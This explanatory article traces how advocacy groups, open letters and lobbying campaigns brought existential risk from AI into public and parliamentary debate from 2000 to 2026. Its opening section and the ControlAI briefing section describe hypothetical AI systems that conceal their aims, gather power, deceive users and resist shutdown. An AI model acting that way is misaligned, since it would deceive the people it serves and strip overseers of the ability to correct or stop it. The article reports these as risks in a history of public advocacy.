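# How advocacy groups brought existential risk from AI into public debate

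## What is existential risk from AI, and why was it rarely argued in public before 2023?

Existential risk (x-risk) from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems could wipe out humanity, or leave people alive but permanently without control over their own future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* introduced the term "existential risk" and reserved it for outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

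In the most common version of the claim, somebody builds a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, and its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal, so a capable enough system would tend to gather power, conceal its aims and resist correction until people could no longer stop it. In versions without a takeover, terrorists or states might use AI to make weapons that could kill everyone, or people might hand one decision after another to machines until human institutions no longer control anything. Those who accept the claim disagree widely about how likely each version is and how soon it could happen.

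Whether a claim like this gets a hearing depends on its legitimacy, the Overton window and its salience, as well as the arguments for it. A claim has legitimacy when a serious person can make it in public without ridicule, whether or not others agree. In 2010 a minister could ask about pandemic planning without losing respect, but probably could not ask about runaway superintelligence. The Overton window is the range of positions that are politically safe to hold at a given time. Same-sex marriage was outside it in most of the United States in 2000 but well inside it fifteen years later. Salience is how much weight people give an issue relative to other issues, as distinct from what they think about it. For example, a voter may tell a pollster that AI needs strict rules but choose a candidate based on petrol prices.

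An outgroup is a group that the listener does not belong to and distrusts. A trade unionist who first hears of AI danger from a technology billionaire may dismiss the warning because of who gave it. Campaigners also distinguish an inside game, which works through private access to officials and companies, from an outside game, which works through public pressure. A researcher plays the inside game by joining an AI company to make it more careful, and the outside game by protesting at its offices.

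### From web forums to a bestseller

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good wrote in the 1950s and 1960s about machines that might surpass their makers, but hardly anyone took up the issue as a cause until around 2000. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute, initially to build a superintelligence. He came to think that such a machine would probably be lethal unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute changed course. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky started in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better. Its members, who came to call themselves rationalists, wrote long posts in their own vocabulary, and few academic computer scientists took part. At Oxford, Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity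 Institute in 2005, in part to study existential risks, according to Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, later supplied much of the money and staff for this work.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its standard form. He argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a brilliant machine could have the sole goal of making more paperclips. Whatever its goal, staying in operation and acquiring resources would help it succeed. Once machines can improve machines, one system might become so much more capable than the others that nobody could correct it, so the work on controlling it has to come first. According to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 magazine article in Transformer, the book took a worry discussed on rationalist blogs and put it on the New York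 Times best-seller list.

Within months, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking also warned publicly about AI. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he described developing AI as "summoning the demon". Hawking told the BBC in December that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

The Future of Life Institute, a charity that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn co-founded in 2014, tried to turn this attention into research. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers from universities and industry, along with economists, lawyers and people who worried about superintelligence. The conference led to an open letter on research priorities, which thousands of people signed, including Hawking, Musk and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. The letter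 was much milder than those of 2023. The signatories asked for work on making AI "robust and beneficial" and attached a list of open questions in computer science, law and economics, but did not mention extinction. Musk gave ten million dollars for grants.

Many well-known researchers still thought the subject silly, or at least badly premature. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the field's main American scholarly society. Of the 80 who replied, about two thirds put superintelligence more than 25 years away and a quarter said it would never come. Etzioni concluded that the experts saw no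 threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Their objection seems right, because a person can think an event is thirty years off and still want to prepare for it.

The wider profession may have been less dismissive of the risk than its best-known members. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, reported that the median machine learning researcher who answered surveys gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that AI would destroy humanity. This figure is only a rough guide, because researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to respond. Scepticism also persisted. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, writes that research on catastrophic AI risk still often meets with disbelief, even from experts.

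### Why many advocates avoided the public

For years afterwards, the field dealt with outsiders much as it had in the 2015 letter, by addressing researchers about research. In August 2017 Zach Freitas-Groff, in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether efforts to make AI safe should include public outreach at all. He described the predominant view as being that only research was useful for the time being, and that even outreach to elites should wait. One answer he received was that nobody yet knew how to make an advanced system safe, so campaigners had little to ask a government for. Freitas-Groff remained unpersuaded that outreach would do harm, though he could now see why it might be a bad idea. His post is useful evidence because it dates from the period, while most other accounts of the field's reticence are recollections from after 2022.

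Fear of encouraging a race to build powerful AI was a major reason for this reticence. People who hear that superintelligence could end the world also hear that it is possible and immensely powerful, and some will mainly notice the second part. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, raised this problem in October 2023 in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, a conversation with a protest organiser arranged by the LessWrong user jacobjacob. Miles was unsure that even explaining the danger to AI companies did more good than harm. MIRI withheld some of its technical findings for a related reason. Its researchers worried that publishing them would help developers build more capable systems and draw investment into the race, according to Euan McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field.

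Events gave this fear some support. According to Transformer, Bostrom's book helped motivate the founding of OpenAI in 2015, and McLean notes that concern for safety played at least some part in the founding of DeepMind and Anthropic. One of his interviewees, the researcher Daniel Filan, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. But these cases are a weak argument for keeping quiet in front of voters, because the people who heard the warning and started AI companies were technologists and wealthy backers, the same audience that the inside game aims at.

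Press coverage was another deterrent. Tegmark complained that newspapers tended to illustrate stories about AI risk with an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. The argument is actually about a very competent system with the wrong goals, which would need no malice or body, only an internet connection. Researchers who had spent years on this distinction expected headlines to obscure it. Later experience suggests they were right to worry about being misunderstood. In September 2023 Holly Elmore, the organiser in jacobjacob's dialogue, ran a protest with what she took to be a simple demand, that Meta should stop releasing the inner workings of its AI models for anyone to copy. Some people found the message too technical, others disliked the activist tone, and someone on Twitter read it as a racist slight on foreign engineers.

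Many also thought the idea was too strange. A politician who took it up would be taking a risk, and the field's language made the problem worse. Two of McLean's interviewees objected to jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimated probability of catastrophe, and to in-group references such as "HPMOR", Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which made newcomers think of a cult. Seeming strange could also damage advocates' standing with the AI researchers they most wanted to persuade. Grace quotes the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who predicted that a push for regulation would fail and would teach AI researchers to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

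The reluctance to argue in public reflected a belief that only a few hundred people needed persuading, because only a few laboratories were going to build the dangerous system. Most of those people lived near San Francisco or in London. Grace doubted the common view that the argument was too sophisticated for anyone outside an intellectual elite, and that if professors on Twitter would not listen, the masses surely could not. She recalled having no trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, including a make-up artist who ranted about it at length and a driver in Santiago who excitedly agreed. These anecdotes don't show that the public considered AI risk a pressing issue, but people who assumed the public could not follow the argument had rarely checked.

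Grace was writing mainly about a narrower silence, a "quasi-taboo" on discussing whether to slow AI down. But it overlapped with the public silence about existential risk, because her list of ways to slow AI included going on television, writing opinion pieces and spreading the message that AI was becoming dangerous. Anyone who ruled out slowing AI therefore lost a major reason to campaign.

Some of the reluctance was a matter of taste. In jacobjacob's dialogue, Miles admitted that his gut told him "advocacy is dumb", because activists shout slogans too simple to be true, with more confidence than anyone could justify. He compared careful thought to work in a semiconductor plant, where one speck of dust ruins the product, and politics to mud wrestling. He feared that people who phrase things to persuade end up believing their own phrasing. He also suggested that many technical people treat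 the problem like a group project at school, where doing all the work yourself looks easier than getting the others to help.

### Elmore's case for going public

Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist and had been around animal-welfare campaigns all her life, began organising PauseAI US in 2023. The group demands a halt to the development of the most capable AI systems. The idea of a pause had just polled well, and she asked safety experts in Berkeley what they thought of it. In her 2026 essay *Overton window shift amnesia*, she recalls them saying that a pause was all but impossible, technically and politically, and that the polls meant little because the issue was not salient to respondents. They also told her that existential risk was too "weird" to build a mass movement on, that politicians would not engage with it, and that superintelligence was coming anyway. Some thought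 regulating AI was wrong as well as futile. This is one campaigner's memory of private conversations three years earlier, and she tells it to show how wrong her critics were, but it fits what Freitas-Groff and Grace had each described before she started.

She told Miles that most people expect anyone who knew of a threat to the whole world to protest in the streets, so they have reason to doubt the sincerity of a movement that only publishes essays. A protest, she said, immediately shows that somebody finds something unacceptable. When he complained about crude slogans, she replied that audiences take away something broader than the words. From "Pause AI", they gather that AI is dangerous and that there is something they could support. Above all, she wanted the burden of proof to fall on developers to show that their systems were safe, rather than on critics to show that they were unsafe.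 She also doubted that the technical route was easier. In biology, she said, a protocol can fail sixty times and then work for no visible reason, and she saw no reason to expect better luck with a machine nobody had yet built.

Miles came to believe that a pause would be better than no pause, but he was not persuaded that *campaigning* for one would leave the world better off, because political efforts so often backfire. That objection is harder to answer, because it requires evidence about what campaigns do rather than arguments about the merits of a pause. Elmore thinks that many insiders have a less respectable motive for holding back. In a June 2025 post in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, on a forum for effective altruists, she described the fear she saw in people's eyes at the thought of losing "legitimacy" by breaking with the AI companies. She was accusing the field of sacrificing its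 legitimacy with the public to gain legitimacy with the laboratories.

### What insiders later called their mistakes

Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean asked 17 people who work on AI safety what big mistakes the field had made. Nine said it had relied too much on long theoretical arguments, mostly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Eight thought the field "too insular". Six said it communicated badly with the wider world, and three said it had underrated the public and government as a route to safety. Those three recalled that most people in the field had long considered policy a dead end and had hoped to solve the technical problem themselves. One interviewee attributed this to a mistrust of governments in rationalist circles and a dislike of consensus views.

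The eight who called the field insular had different complaints. Two were referring to its quarrel with AI ethicists, who study present harms such as racial bias. Safety people had dismissed the ethicists, arguing that extinction mattered infinitely more. Two wanted more contact with academia, where reviewers might have caught weak work. Two thought computer scientists ignored what social scientists know about norms and values, and two objected to the jargon. Elmore, one of the 17, suspected the insularity was deliberate, because the rationalists preferred to be around people who thought like them.

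The interviewees disagreed about tone. Four thought that some voices were too extreme or too weird, citing Yudkowsky's certainty of doom and PauseAI's style of protest. David Krueger, an academic researcher, thought the field was too timid. He considered "AI might take over" a clear way to state the concern, and one that people noticed. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, focused on the field's conduct. It raised large sums, sought influence inside companies and governments, and kept its information secret, which an outsider would find hard to distinguish from a plain pursuit of power. He recommended earning legitimacy through openness, competence and a clear public account of the risks.

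McLean chose his interviewees partly for their range of opinions and partly because they were easy to reach, and he warns against treating them as a sample of the field. All of them already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised it. His counts are minimums, since people who did not raise a theme might have agreed with it if asked. Even so, the interviews offer little support for a mass campaign. Only three of the 17 interviewees brought up the neglect of the public and of policy. Three said it was a mistake to advocate a pause, which Elmore was demanding in street protests, and one was in favour of advocating it.

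One commenter on the LessWrong version, *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, suggested that the early technical focus could have been right for its time, because the early rationalists had so little political talent that they would probably have failed at policy and might have made things worse. He also thought that much of the field's behaviour was "essentially a trauma response" to two decades in which the scientific establishment had ignored it.

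## How did open letters make extinction a news subject in 2023?

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and over a million people were using it within days. Online news coverage did not pick up until January and February 2023, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, around the time Microsoft built a chatbot into its search engine and Google announced one. OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March. The press was already writing about AI every day when AI scientists and campaigners issued four prominent warnings over the next eleven weeks.

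### A six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published in the last week of March, was much blunter than the charity's 2015 letter. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to cover every major developer. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose one. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outsiders would audit whether developers followed them. The signatories also asked for longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

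The letter does not contain the word "extinction". The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate all the jobs, develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of civilization. People worried about fake news could therefore sign alongside people who expected a machine takeover. For a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signatories in *Why They're Worried*. In August, Wired reported that relatively few of the interviewees were worried about a looming threat to humanity itself, and that many did not expect a pause to happen. The paper was not peer reviewed, and people who agree to an interview may not be typical of those who sign.

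According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the charity's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several other groups. Bengio, a Montreal professor, had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT. The other signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, first saw the text when they were asked to sign it. Within days the charity counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the total number of signatures later passed 31,000.

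Some of the early signatures were fake because the letter leaked onto social media before its planned release, and pranksters signed for people who had never seen it. The charity tightened its checks, but the fake signatures were especially damaging because the letter's main strength was its list of names.

The charity called the reaction "intense". In the same week an American group, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO urged governments to adopt a global ethics framework for AI. The charity counted both as signs of momentum, but UNESCO's member states had agreed to that framework in 2021, and it deals mainly with human rights. In April, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act responded more directly to the letter. They found some of its claims alarmist but agreed that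 AI needed serious political attention, and they asked the American president and the head of the European Commission to call a summit.

Much of the argument was about the demand itself. The charity suggested using the amount of computation used in training to judge whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". It said six months was too short for China to catch up. It also thought that the laboratories would privately like a pause but that none could stop alone, so a joint public commitment would relieve the pressure on all of them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Several scholars who study AI's present harms called the letter a distraction, although their paper was the first in its references.

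### An article and a resignation

Eliezer Yudkowsky had declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and TIME published his reasons on 29 March. He wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and he wanted states to track every advanced chip sold. He also argued that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban, even at some risk of nuclear war.

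The next day a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's prediction, and people in the briefing room laughed. Their laughter shows how little legitimacy the claim had at that point, even though a major magazine had printed it. Some advocates hoped that an extreme demand would make a six-month pause look moderate. Others feared that readers would remember only the airstrikes. Nobody seems to have measured either effect at the time.

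Geoffrey Hinton was much harder to dismiss. He had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, when few others believed in them. On 1 May the New York Times reported that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He issued no petition or list of demands. He said he had changed his mind about how soon machines might become more intelligent than people, and that part of him now regretted his life's work.

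Hinton had made much the same point in March, while he still worked for Google. He told CBS that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years but now thought it might take 20 or less. He also said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. By May he had resigned to speak about the risk, which made it harder to suspect him of promoting a product. But he was also 75 and ready to retire, and he said publicly that Google had acted responsibly, so his resignation was less of a protest than some headlines implied.

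Officials were busy with AI that month, and not only because of Hinton. ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reported that Altman met President Biden and Vice-President Harris at the White House in May and later testified to Congress. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he told the legislators. The commercial success of ChatGPT would probably have brought him to Washington anyway.

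### One sentence

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy charity in San Francisco, published a statement consisting of a single 22-word sentence. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", along with other dangers to whole societies, among them pandemics and nuclear war.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Hinton and Bengio also signed, as did professors from Chinese universities and the researchers who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Staff confirmed each name by email or personal contact, because the pause letter had shown that such checks were necessary. Some signatories were known for their work on older dangers, including the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the cryptographer Martin Hellman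 and Angela Kane, formerly the UN's chief disarmament official. No leader of Meta signed. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thought the fear of extinction was absurd.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was kept short because, according to its preamble, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and "the succinct statement below aims to overcome this obstacle and open up discussion". Some critics of the earlier pause letter had thought it exaggerated the danger, while others accepted the danger but disliked the remedy. Dan Hendrycks, the charity's director, also had a tactical reason for brevity, which was to avoid a dispute over remedies. "We didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions," he told the New York Times, in remarks repeated by Techyes, because a long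 list "dilutes the message".

The statement succeeded at least in collecting signatures. Altman had criticised the pause letter as too vague and Yudkowsky had rejected it as too weak, but both signed the statement. A post on Scott Worley's website, *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), singled out Yudkowsky's signature and welcomed the sentence as a narrow way to build consensus. Bill Gates had written in March that the problem of AI running out of control was no more urgent than it had been a few months earlier. He could sign two months later without taking that back, because a "global priority" need not be new or imminent. The statement also did not require signatories to give a probability or a date, or to say what anyone should do.

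A statement like this can lend a claim legitimacy by borrowing authority. Few readers can check an argument about the goals of a future machine, but they can see that the field's most cited scientists take it seriously. When people cannot judge a view itself, they use information about who holds it, which political scientists call a source cue. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also borrowed authority, because governments already had ministries and treaties for both.

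The other way affects the experts themselves. In the preamble, the charity said it wanted to create "common knowledge", which in game theory means something that everyone knows, and that everyone knows everyone else knows. A professor may worry about extinction but say nothing because she assumes her colleagues would laugh, and they may be keeping quiet for the same reason. The surveys Grace had reported did little to help, because anonymous answers don't show the professor whether the person in the next office agrees with her, as a public list of names does. Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" and said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", a mostly hostile name for those who expect AI to destroy humanity.

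Signatures are weaker evidence about the danger itself. The press release claimed that the coalition was "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems, but a list of names shows only that the people on it are willing to say so. The release's headline also put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", whereas the signatories had agreed only that both belonged among the world's priorities.

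### What officials did with the sentence

When reporters asked about the statement at the White House in May, the press secretary answered soberly that AI was a very powerful technology and that its risks had to be controlled first. The same subject had drawn laughter in the same room two months earlier. The contrast suggests that the subject was being taken more seriously, but it isn't a fair test, because the March question was about an article that discussed airstrikes and the May question was about a statement signed by eminent scientists.

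The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wrote that his government was looking at the statement "very carefully", and about a week later he announced an international summit on AI safety. In a headline quoted on a University of Nottingham blog, The Times reported that the United States would join the summit "to rein in 'existential' AI risk". But Sunak had met Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and his office's account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats. The statement may have made it easier for him to raise publicly the concerns he had been hearing in private.

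In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament and presented it as a warning from people who develop and study AI. She then proposed an international panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one for climate. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts the speech with an American government paper of 2016 and a Commission paper of 2021, neither of which listed societal collapse as a risk of AI. He believes the change served the companies, and he points out that von der Leyen praised their voluntary rules seconds later. He also says that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the sentence, but they had signed a charity's text. His evidence that the official vocabulary changed is still useful, especially because he regrets the change.

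The statement's brevity had attracted signatories, and it probably helped here too. Von der Leyen could quote the whole text in a few seconds without promising to stop anything. If she had endorsed the pause letter, people would have asked her when the pause would start.

### How much of the news was about extinction?

In June, TIME ran a cover with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY", with the letters A and I highlighted in the last word. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes a press "flooded with doomsday scenarios" at this time. Heaven, in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, was also struck by how many prominent people had given such warnings. Researchers who count articles have found less of this coverage than these accounts suggest.

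Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023. They used software to label each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as somebody giving a warning, and compared articles from before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and the warning label became three times as common. The number of articles grew much faster, from an average of 132 a month to 842. These figures imply that danger-related articles rose from about 50 a month to nearly 380, mostly because there was much more news about AI of every kind.

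Two of the researchers' annotators then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from before the launch and half from after. One judged AI to be the source of danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other found 31 and 67.5 per cent. The share of sentences describing very broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent by one count and from 16 to 30.5 by the other. Some of those sentences may have been about extinction, but the category also included any vague mention of "AI risks". Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of the overall shift to worries about fraud and abuse. Their data stop the day after the Center for AI Safety published its sentence, so they don't cover what followed.

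Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) give a separate figure for extinction in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to pick out the 16,312 that reported a harm or risk, then to sort the harms into categories.

| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
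|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk thus appeared in about 1,180 articles, less than 3 per cent of everything the team had collected on AI. That number is rough because the model's categories often differed from those chosen by human coders, and the sample left out articles behind paywalls. Allaham and colleagues also did not report the figures by month, so 7.2 per cent is an average over almost three years, including the year before anyone signed the letters.

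Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk in 9.1 per cent of their articles, compared with 6.8 per cent for left-leaning outlets. In another study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) looked more closely at American outlets. When writing about unsafe AI systems, those on the right tended to describe mass harm, extinction or loss of control over civilization, while those on the left tended to describe chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break. This split is a little surprising, given how many of the signatories were university professors.

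The Swedish study *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) comes closest to a comparison over time. It sorted articles by whether they argued mainly about short-term risk, long-term risk or no risk. Starting in January 2023, two months before the pause letter, articles about short-term risk increased sharply and articles about long-term risk only modestly, while most articles made no argument about risk. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of one newspaper each from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, from June 2020 to September 2023. A recurring theme in that coverage was that AI was inevitable but its outcome was still open, which fits poorly with a call for a pause.

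None of these studies measures the share of AI coverage that concerned extinction before March 2023 and again after May, so they can't show how much the letters added. Counting articles also misses prominence, since a magazine cover counts the same as a paragraph on an inside page. At most, the figures show that extinction became a regular but minor subject in the press during a boom in AI news that ChatGPT had started. The letters may have affected the terms of the debate more than the amount of coverage. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 with 57 interviews of AI professionals, and identified whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of three main debates about the technology. The pause letter had put that question to a wide public months after Grace called it nearly taboo in her own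 circle.

### Signatures without obligations

No pause followed the letter, which had no legal force. Most signatories were in no position to pause the work, because only a handful of companies could train a system stronger than GPT-4. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed. Kayser-Bril notes that the executives who signed, including Musk, did not keep to it either. Musk announced his AI company, xAI, in July and released its first chatbot in November. OpenAI and Google also released new models before the end of the year.

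The extinction statement could not fail in this way, because its signatories had promised nothing. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it and kept building more powerful systems. They could defend this as consistent with the text, on the grounds that they were reducing the risk by getting there first and taking more care than their rivals. Two co-founders of xAI also appear on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories. A reader who saw the heads of the leading companies warn of extinction and keep building could reasonably conclude that they did not mean the warning, or that they meant it but could not stop. The Future of Life Institute returned to explicit demands in 2025, with a call to prohibit superintelligence.

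## How have advocates approached legislators and elections?

In 2023, scientists and executives signed a statement warning of the risk of extinction from AI. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, later asked members of the British parliament, one at a time, to sign a statement repeating that warning.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, describes her own briefings in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. When the group began in September 2024, it had no contacts in Parliament. She and her colleagues approached members of every party without an introduction and usually went to meetings in pairs. By February 2026 she had given 140 first briefings, 126 to members in person and 14 to their staff alone. About 42 per cent were with MPs, 35 per cent with members of the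 House of Lords, and the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

Many members were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to do so, and that leading experts don't know how to prevent it. García Martínez found that a member's background, such as training in computer science or an interest in environmental problems, mattered more than party, though she had expected large differences between parties. One member stopped her halfway through an explanation and complained that being "very aware" of the problem was no help without something to do about it. García Martínez now brings up practical steps earlier.

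In the statement, members first note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They then welcome specialised AI for science and medicine but declare that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, they call on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. ControlAI kept the word "extinction" in the text even though the staffers and MPs who first saw it all warned, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it."

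The first supporters were the hardest to win because they had no colleagues who had already joined to point to. The number then grew steadily from about ten to 40 or 50 as the briefings continued. After that, García Martínez writes, supporters began introducing their colleagues and meetings became easier to get. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that the list had more than 100 supporters.

By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed on to ControlAI's campaign, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. About three staff did the British parliamentary work. Roughly 48.5 per cent of the politicians who met them and did not already support the campaign went on to sign. Constituents also sent more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website, but lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to these.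 The analysis declares an obvious conflict of interest, since both authors belong to a volunteer group that ControlAI staff helped to found.

Signatures have come more slowly since the first hundred, which took about 13 months from the start of systematic briefings, or nearly eight a month. The next 25 took about five months, and in August 2026 ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the group's home page, still gave the total as "over 125". García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", which may be true of speeches and debates. The conversion rate should also be read with care, since politicians who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email.

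### What the members agreed to

Members who signed committed themselves to less than the word "extinction" suggests. In the first part they only report what other people have said, so they did not have to estimate the risk themselves. In the third they ask the government to keep a promise it had already made, so even loyal backbenchers could sign. Only the sentence about national and global security gives their own judgement about superintelligence. ControlAI has since begun arguing for a prohibition, and its home page shows the supporters below a call for one. Some of them have demanded a prohibition in debates and articles, but signing did not commit the others to that position.

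The signatures are better evidence about legitimacy, because they show that the subject had become safe to raise, at least in Westminster. The staffers had predicted that no politician would risk being associated with talk of extinction, but more than a hundred signed, including a former minister for AI.

Some of ControlAI's supporters in Parliament went further. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, one of them about an international moratorium. In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted an amendment to a cyber security bill with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from three parties sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened severe harm. The Commons had not considered it by early May. A government with a majority can defeat such an amendment, and ControlAI has fewer than 50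 supporters in the Commons, about 7 per cent of MPs.

lgonza compares the campaign with eight others in Britain and places it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to gather 246 members. For MPs alone, however, ControlAI was not the fastest. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, though it had a popular cause and well-connected leaders. Friends of the Earth persuaded 412 MPs to sign a motion for a climate change law, which is a small commitment, but about 200,000 people also wrote to their MPs and Parliament passed the law within three and a half years.

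ControlAI had much less access to the people who write government bills. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with industry and its allies, and roughly one with ControlAI. lgonza acknowledges that these figures aren't directly comparable, because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, and because ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies.

The group has since taken the method abroad. By August 2026 it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, Canada, the United States and Germany, and more than 30 lawmakers had supported its campaign in Canada. One employee met 100 lawmakers there in about nine months, and a series of parliamentary hearings followed. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* lists witnesses from ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, so much of what the Canadian committees heard came from campaigners. In Washington,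 the group met 18 members of Congress and staff from over 90 offices with the equivalent of little more than one full-time employee.

### The Center for AI Policy

An earlier group, the Center for AI Policy, lobbied Congress for about two years and closed in 2025. It wanted a licensing system for the most powerful AI, with independent auditors, secure hardware, legal liability for harm and emergency powers for the government. Because Congress was unlikely to pass all of this, the group also drafted smaller measures, such as protection for whistleblowers in AI companies.

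Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional aides and eight briefings on Capitol Hill, and invited safety researchers to demonstrate dangerous AI behaviour to officials. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, estimated that the average aide had only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Three offices accepted the group's changes to their draft bills, one of which gave a safety office wider powers. Tom Kean Jr., a congressman the group had endorsed, later questioned the heads of AI companies in language similar to the group's. A former employee who wrote about the closure admitted that nobody really knows how much difference the work made.

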